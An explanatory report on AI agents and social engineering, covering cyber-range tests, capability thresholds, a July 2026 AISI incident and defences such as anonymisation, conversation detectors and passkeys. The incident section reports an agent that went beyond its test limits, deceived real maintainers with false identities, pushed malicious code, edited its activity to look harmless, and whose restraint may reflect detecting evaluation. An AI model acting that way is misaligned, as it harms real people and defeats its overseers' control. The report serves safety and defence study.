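It is hard to know whether the lack of employees made the range easier or harder to attack. An agent couldn't trick anyone into giving up a login, which may be the easiest way into many companies, but nobody could notice an intruder either. The range's computers had automated protection, but there was no security team, and no human or AI responded to alerts.

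Its design also made employees less relevant than they would be elsewhere. All the systems were on the company's own premises, which AISI says is unusual today because most organisations use cloud services to check logins. A login for such a service may work from anywhere, so an attacker who gets one from an employee may not need to break into the internal network.

Tests by human attackers on real organisations show how people affect an attack, which a range can miss if it has no people in it. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes exercises in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, attacked two organisations to test their defences. At the first, its team sent phishing emails from an internal address and compromised four workstations. Security software raised alerts, but the defenders didn't respond effectively.

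At the second organisation, three employees clicked malicious links, and security staff ended CISA's access by isolating their computers after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes. The exercise could continue only after the organisation's IT staff ran CISA's program on a chosen computer inside the network. If CISA had started from that computer, it would have missed the stage at which this organisation's defences worked. The agents in Zero Energy, by contrast, usually worked for many hours with no one trying to remove them.

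### What counts as a dangerous cyber capability

Developers set their own thresholds for deciding when a model is dangerous. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Constantin reports that AISI thought the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

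The first condition is purely technical. A model could meet the second with an attack that begins by studying an employee, but also with one that doesn't involve dealing with a person. A "Critical" rating is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would profile somebody or hold a deceptive conversation. A model below the threshold might do both well, as the much older models in the phishing and chatbot trials did.

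Security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates for three kinds of short challenge, all of them technical:

| Challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on the simulated network attacks but never solved Zero Energy, a longer task, so high scores on short tasks don't guarantee success on a long one. The same may be true of reconnaissance. An agent that reliably finds an employee's job title might still fail to turn it into a pretext that stays convincing throughout a phone call.

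Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the model beat AISI's range, a hardened network, every time. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" isn't a fixed standard and Zero Energy had the faults described above.

Laboratories summarise tests like these in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. A developer whose cyber tests include no human targets may still have tested persuasion and reported it under manipulation, or tested profiling and reported it under privacy. Anyone checking a system card for the risks covered here would therefore need to look beyond the cyber scores.

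### The July 2026 incident

The clearest example of an agent studying people during a cyber test occurred in July 2026, when AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. The comparison wasn't designed to measure this behaviour. The agents had internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, directed at real people and organisations. Its totals imply this breakdown:

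| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate of nine in 43 (21%) is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort. That agent also left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

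That agent was trying to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

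The agent also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were careful rather than because of a technical barrier.

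### Why the agent turned to people

AISI concluded that the agent was still trying to complete its assigned task. The instructions didn't tell it to deceive anybody, but they didn't forbid social engineering or restrict what it did online. In several runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended limits to solve the challenge. The error can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs an agent went beyond those limits even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly.

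AISI warns that it saw only a few events, under conditions that don't match those of publicly available models, and can't estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, it also didn't know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. If the agent took the maintainer for part of the simulation, it would have believed it was deceiving a character in an exercise, although the maintainer was a real person under pressure.

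Outside experts disagreed about how surprising this was. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that calling this "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind it, and she worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to cause harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts more weight on the fact that the agents repeatedly chose routes their operators hadn't authorised. He notes that several developers' models have behaved similarly, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

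Both views raise a similar worry about reconnaissance. Mitchell is right that the agent had a hacking task, but AISI had given it a technical challenge, and the agent decided on its own that researching and deceiving a person might help. An attacker with a comparable agent might not have to ask for a profile of anyone. A model provider that watches for such requests would then find nothing suspicious in the attacker's instructions and would have to look at what the agent did.

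The incident is weaker evidence about how well an agent would do this. The agent was trying to get its code approved, not to obtain a password, and the maintainer it pressed refused. Maintainers are also unusually easy to study and approach, because much of their work is public and they regularly hear from strangers who want something approved. An accounts clerk is harder to research, though help-desk workers also regularly get requests from strangers.

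In a further investigation published in October, AISI (2026) treated the incident partly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model didn't reliably act as intended or stay within its limits. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected they were being evaluated.

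The behaviour may have continued after Mythos 5. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post for the security company Socket, Gooding reports similar attempts by OpenAI's later model. This is weaker evidence of reconnaissance than the July case, because a model can attack a maintainer's project without researching the maintainer.

The disagreement about why newer models behave well in tests affects how far anyone can rely on that behaviour. If better training explains it, an agent should also leave people alone when it works for a real company. If the models are responding to signs of a test, their restraint might disappear once they have access to real staff pages and a working email account.

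## 2023 to 2026: defences and how they did when tested

Defenders cannot rely on agents not to target people, so they have to interrupt the attack at some stage. Their first opportunity is when people decide what to put online, before an attacker has done anything.

### Removing clues from text

In the 2023 Reddit test, Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on anonymised comments. They used a commercial Microsoft tool that replaces personal details with asterisks. It removed places, names, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money, and even words such as "husband". GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

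The paper breaks the results down by how hard a human reader had found each clue, for the five facts that the tool covered:

| Difficulty | Original text | Anonymised text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (more or less stated) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 (often needs a web search) | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

The anonymisation tool worked best on facts that people had stated outright, which GPT-4 then guessed less accurately than facts they had only implied. The tool can delete "Melbourne" but misses a mention of a hook turn, which also points there. The small fall in the bottom row means little, since that class had only 13 labels and the difference is one correct guess.

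*Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), from the same group, uses language models to anonymise text. One model guesses the writer's personal facts and explains which clues it used, then a second model rewrites the text to hide those clues. Over three rounds, the accuracy of the guesses fell from 66.3% to 45.3%. These results aren't directly comparable with the Microsoft tool's, because the starting accuracy was well below the 85.5% that GPT-4 scored on the 2023 profiles.

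A rewrite like this loses detail. "A hook turn" might become "a slow junction", which does no harm in a complaint about commuting but makes a question about how to make a hook turn impossible to answer. The paper reports that the models hid more personal information than older anonymisers did and kept the text more useful. An attacker whose guesses are right 45% of the time could still send plausible bulk emails, but would struggle to get through an identity check.

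Anonymisation can work better on formal documents. Lermen and colleagues cite a study of court decisions in which models often re-identified people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised judgments. But a judgment is a single edited document, whereas a Reddit user may leave years of comments.

### Publishing less

The surest protection is not to post identifying details, but Lermen and colleagues point out that posts containing them make online communities worthwhile. They suggest that websites limit automated access, detect programs that copy pages in bulk, and restrict large downloads. These measures would slow a search through 89,000 accounts much more than a search through one person's posts.

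Employers have less freedom than individuals to remove personal information. According to Czybik and colleagues, universities and public bodies often can't remove staff names, roles and email addresses, because they have to be transparent and people need to reach them. The researchers recommend removing only unnecessary personal details.

The Braunschweig experiment gives a rough idea of how much cleaning up public information could achieve. Employees with public information clicked on 10.4% of the tailored emails and 5.9% of the generic ones. If a clean-up left attackers able to send only generic emails, it would prevent about 45 clicks per 1,000 emails and leave about 59.

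A partial clean-up might achieve much less. The employees with the shortest profiles clicked on tailored emails twice as often as those with the longest, so a few remaining facts may be enough to write a convincing message. Which facts an employer removes probably matters more than how many. In the September 2026 survey of working adults, only a coworker's name and a shared project clearly made people more willing to click, so a page listing who works with whom on what would be a sensible one to remove first.

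### Refusal and monitoring by model providers

The company that runs an attacker's model may be able to stop it from collecting public facts, but companies rarely did so in 2023. Staab and colleagues found that Meta's and OpenAI's models refused none of the requests to infer facts about Reddit users, while Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive topics such as domestic violence, so a different safety filter may have caused them. The researchers told all four companies about their findings before publication, and describe an active discussion but no specific changes.

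More recent evidence suggests that some products have become stricter, at least with openly intrusive requests. In February 2026, Lin, Pi and colleagues asked Claude and ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to compile a profile of a named person, and both often refused (*Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*). This doesn't show how much refusals have increased, because the paper gives no refusal rate and the 2023 request was different, supplying anonymous comments and asking for facts such as age and city.

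The refusals also blocked legitimate use, because the people in this test had agreed to take part. The request included this fact, but a provider can't easily check it. A provider with a strict rule will therefore also turn away journalists, recruiters and people who want to see what strangers can find out about them.

Refusals by commercial products didn't prevent profiling, because Lin and colleagues could build their own system on open-weight Qwen models. They gave it only the names of ten consenting people. About 81% of the facts it reported were correct, and it found 73% of those available. A human analyst was more accurate (95%) and found more of the facts (93%), but took 4.2 hours compared with the system's 1.5.

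Lermen and colleagues argue more generally against relying on refusals. Their re-identification method summarises posts, searches for similar profiles and ranks the results. Ordinary customers ask for the same tasks, so the researchers are pessimistic that providers can detect and block this kind of misuse. Their agent failed to name 22 of the 33 interviewed scientists, but they counted refusals together with cases in which it had no answer, so their results don't show how often safeguards stopped it.

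Lermen and colleagues' argument is strongest against safeguards that judge each request separately. A provider can also monitor an account over time, which makes it easier to notice a customer who summarises one stranger's posts, searches for that person and then does the same for 400 others. Google and Anthropic already close accounts after spotting suspicious patterns, which partly answers the argument. But an attacker can spread the work over several providers or use an open-weight model, so that no single company sees the pattern.

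### Detecting a manipulative conversation

Once an attacker makes contact, software could read the conversation and warn the target. To test this, Ai, Kumarage and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs*, had GPT-4-Turbo write 1,400 LinkedIn-style conversations in which a stranger claims to be an academic collaborator, a funder, a journalist or a recruiter. About half of the strangers want sensitive information for malicious purposes. The rest ask only for what they reasonably need, or for nothing sensitive.

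In some conversations, a second model played the target. It protected its information in only about one in ten of the malicious conversations whose intent was reasonably clear. This result is weak evidence of how easily models are deceived, because the instructions in the paper's appendix tell the target to be gullible.

The researchers' detector, ConvoSentinel, works in three stages:

1. A small model flags each message in which the stranger asks for sensitive information.
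2. Another model compares the flagged message and its context with similar examples from earlier conversations, and judges whether the request is malicious.
3. A model reads the whole conversation, along with these findings, and makes the final decision.

ConvoSentinel scored an F1 of 0.80, averaged over malicious and harmless conversations, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.78 when given just two examples. With only 360 test conversations, that difference is weak evidence that ConvoSentinel is more accurate, but it was cheaper because it needed 61.5% less input text. It scored lower than GPT-4-Turbo on conversations with recruiters (0.75 against 0.89), which matters because attackers often pose as recruiters. After five messages, ConvoSentinel scored 0.74.

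Ai and colleagues report F1 scores but not a false-alarm rate, which can be roughly estimated from the scores. The test set had 191 malicious and 169 harmless conversations, and the F1 for malicious conversations alone was 0.81. These numbers fit a detector that caught about 153 of the malicious conversations (80%) and wrongly flagged about 34 of the harmless ones (20%). Because the published scores are rounded, the false-alarm rate could be from about 14% to 26%.

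Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, gave the simulated victims different personalities. The stranger was malicious in 900 of the 1,350 conversations. Existing detectors had the most trouble when the victim had revealed nothing sensitive but had begun to trust the attacker. This is a serious weakness against attackers who spend weeks building trust before they send a link.

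The researchers' own detector, SE-OmniGuard, uses small models to examine the victim's personality, the attacker's tactics and the information requested, and a larger model to make the decision. It was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for ConvoSentinel. However, the researchers gave it the victim's personality in advance, which a real system would have to infer.

SE-OmniGuard's result also seems to come partly from raising more alarms. The paper describes a test set with twice as many malicious conversations as harmless ones, but its scores fit 300 of each. If there were 300 of each, SE-OmniGuard caught 246 malicious conversations (82%) and wrongly flagged 58 harmless ones (19%). Of those false alarms, 42 came from the 100 harmless conversations with funding bodies. GPT-4o-mini, working alone and without examples, caught 47 malicious conversations and raised no false alarms.

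### Warnings while the conversation is still going

A warning is most useful before the target acts. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 invented conversations between a renter and someone offering a home, 240 of which were scams that ended in a request for documents and a fee. A defending model read each conversation in stages. At each stage it could let the renter continue, advise them to check something, warn them of a risk or stop the exchange.

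| Defender | Stepped in on scams | Also named the right problem | Stepped in on genuine offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (small) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (small) | 24.2% | 11.7% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 44.6% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.4% | 34.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.3% | 81.3% | 1.7% |

Llama stepped in more often on genuine offers than on scams, so its warnings were misleading. Claude did far better, and always stepped in before the scammer made the harmful request. Models didn't always warn about problems they recognised. When GPT-4.1 mini read whole conversations at once, it correctly identified a false identity in 31 of 60 cases but advised the renter to continue in every one.

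Claude missed nine scams, all of one type, in which the contact used real or plausible details but had no control over the property. Even when Claude intervened in a scam of this type, it usually named the wrong problem first. These cases are the most like a pretext built on good reconnaissance, because the true details make the story believable. The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the scammers' messages were fixed in advance, so the scammers couldn't respond to a warning.

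False alarms matter a great deal because most conversations are harmless. Suppose, with an invented figure, that one in every 1,000 conversations is malicious. In 100,000 conversations, a defender with Claude's rates would catch about 96 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 1,700 harmless exchanges:

precision = 96 / (96 + 1,700) ≈ 5%

With SE-OmniGuard's estimated rates, precision would be about 0.4%. Claude's false-alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on one mistake in 60 genuine conversations. A polite suggestion to check someone's identity is a minor interruption, but people who see one in every few chats will probably start to ignore it. A detector might do better if it warned users only when a stranger asked for a login or a code.

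### Email filters

Filters have a similar problem with individual emails. Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial spam filter and a second security system flagged only one of 3,949 phishing emails. The paper doesn't explain how it ran this check, and 3,949 doesn't match any of its groups of recipients. During the phishing exercise itself, the filter was set to accept email from the researchers' server. The links were also harmless, so a filter that checks links would have found nothing malicious. The result is good evidence that the wording didn't give the emails away, but it is a poor estimate of how many a filter would miss in a real attack.

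A filter has more evidence when it compares many emails. Czybik and colleagues note that the sender names in their experiment could have revealed the whole campaign. Writing a different email for each person costs about 3 cents, but registering a new web domain for each would cost much more, so large campaigns tend to reuse domains. An attacker who emails only a four-person payments team leaves far less of a pattern to detect.

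### Training

Most large employers also train their staff. Czybik and colleagues cite studies that disagree on whether this works. Staff at the university they studied clicked on 6.0% of delivered emails in two training exercises in 2024, while the click rate for generic emails in the later experiment was 3.9%. The researchers suggest that people may be getting better at spotting such messages.

Part of this improvement comes from the large share of generic emails that went to employees with no public information. Weighting employees with and without such information by their share of the whole staff gives

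0.52 × 5.9% + 0.48 × 3.6% ≈ 4.8%

so more than 40% of the apparent improvement disappears. The emails also differed between exercises, which makes the remaining difference hard to interpret.

There is even less evidence about training against tailored messages. The briefing before the Braunschweig emails included links to training material, but there was no untrained group for comparison, so nobody can tell how many people would have clicked without it. In another experiment, which Czybik and colleagues cite, people clicked more when they had received no warning.

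In a short survey completed by only 19 people, those who had received tailored emails said they had felt little pressure to click. Respondents generally found the model-written emails plausible, including the generic one. They found the human-written password email less plausible, perhaps because it resembled earlier exercises. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that training staff to look for urgency and familiar password tricks would not prepare them for a polite conference invitation.

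Training would have to work extremely well to protect a large organisation by itself. If it halved the click rate for tailored emails to 5.2%, an attacker who wrote to 50 people would still have a good chance of at least one click:

1 − (1 − 0.052)⁵⁰ ≈ 93%

For this reason, Czybik and colleagues put more trust in technical measures that limit the harm after a click. They recommend requiring a second proof of identity for critical services, giving each account only the access it needs, and dividing networks so an intruder can't move freely.

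### Why passkeys resist fake login pages

Some types of second proof resist phishing better than others. If a user types a password and a one-time code into a fake page, the attacker can immediately enter both on the real one, because nothing in the code shows which site the user meant it for. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore doesn't count codes that people type in by hand as resistant to phishing.

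A passkey replaces the typed secret with a pair of linked cryptographic keys. It works as follows:

1. When the user sets up a passkey, their device creates the two keys. It keeps the private key, gives the website the public key, and records the website's address.
2. When the user wants to log in, the website sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser tells the device which website is really open, and the device looks for a passkey that belongs to that address.
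4. If it finds one, the user approves the login, for example with a fingerprint or PIN. The device then produces a signature that covers both the challenge and the address:

   signature = Sign(private key, challenge, website address)

5. The website uses the public key to check the signature.

On a fake page, the process stops at the third step, because the device has no passkey for that address. The attacker could pass on a challenge from the real website, but any signature the device made would contain the wrong address, and the real website would reject it. The user doesn't have to notice that the page is fake. A hardware security key works the same way, except that the private key stays inside a small physical device, while many passkeys synchronise between a user's phones and computers.

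A passkey also makes most reconnaissance useless for a fake login page. A more convincing pretext may bring more people to the page, but they have no secret to type there. The phishing experiments in Braunschweig and in 2024 didn't measure how much difference this makes, because both ended when the recipient clicked the link. The protection depends on the website no longer accepting passwords, because a fake page can ask for one instead.

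### Recovery questions and help desks

A strong login gives little protection if an attacker can bypass it by claiming to have lost their device. NIST's digital identity guidelines don't accept answers to personal questions as proof of identity for logging in. Such answers can be guessed, as Google's 2015 data show, and some, such as a mother's maiden name, can't be changed after they leak. Better alternatives include recovery codes that the user saves in advance, which an attacker can't learn by reading about the user.

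Help desks have the same weakness when staff identify callers by what the callers know. Switching to passkeys would not by itself prevent the kind of reset that Okta described, because the help desk could let an impostor register a new passkey and get into the account without stealing the employee's.

It is safer to call the employee back on a number already on file, or to have a manager who knows the employee confirm the request, because neither check depends on how much the caller has learned about the employee. Both checks delay people who really have lost a phone, so busy staff will be tempted to make exceptions, especially when the caller has a good pretext.

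### Session theft and other gaps

Passkeys protect the login, but malware that later copies the login token can let an attacker in without logging in again. Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen token works, and tying the token to the user's device can make a copy useless on other devices.

A passkey would not have protected the people who gave app-specific passwords to the group posing as State Department staff, because they knowingly created the passwords while logged in to Google's real website. A company can reduce this risk by blocking such passwords.

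The defences therefore stop quite different attacks:

| Defence | Tailored email with a fake login page | Long chat that ends in a request for access | Call to a help desk | Malware that copies a login token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing less | Makes the email less convincing | Makes the story less convincing | Leaves the caller with fewer answers | Little effect |
| Refusal and monitoring | Only if the attacker uses a monitored model | Only if the attacker uses a monitored model | Only if the attacker uses a monitored model | Little effect |
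| Conversation detector | Little effect | May warn the target | No effect on an ordinary call | May warn before installation |
| Filters and staff training | Stop some emails | Training may help | Only if help-desk staff have training | May stop the email that delivers it |
| Passkeys | Stop the theft | Don't stop the user granting access | Don't stop a careless reset | Don't protect the token |
| Calling back on a known number | No effect | No effect | Stops most impostors | No effect |

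The first two rows describe the only defences that act on reconnaissance itself, and they only make it harder or more expensive. An attacker who needs one login can choose a different employee. The login and call-back rules reduce what an attacker can do with correct facts. If a company gives its accounts clerk a passkey but lets the help desk reset her login for anyone who knows her manager's name and start date, an attacker who looks up those facts can still get into her account.
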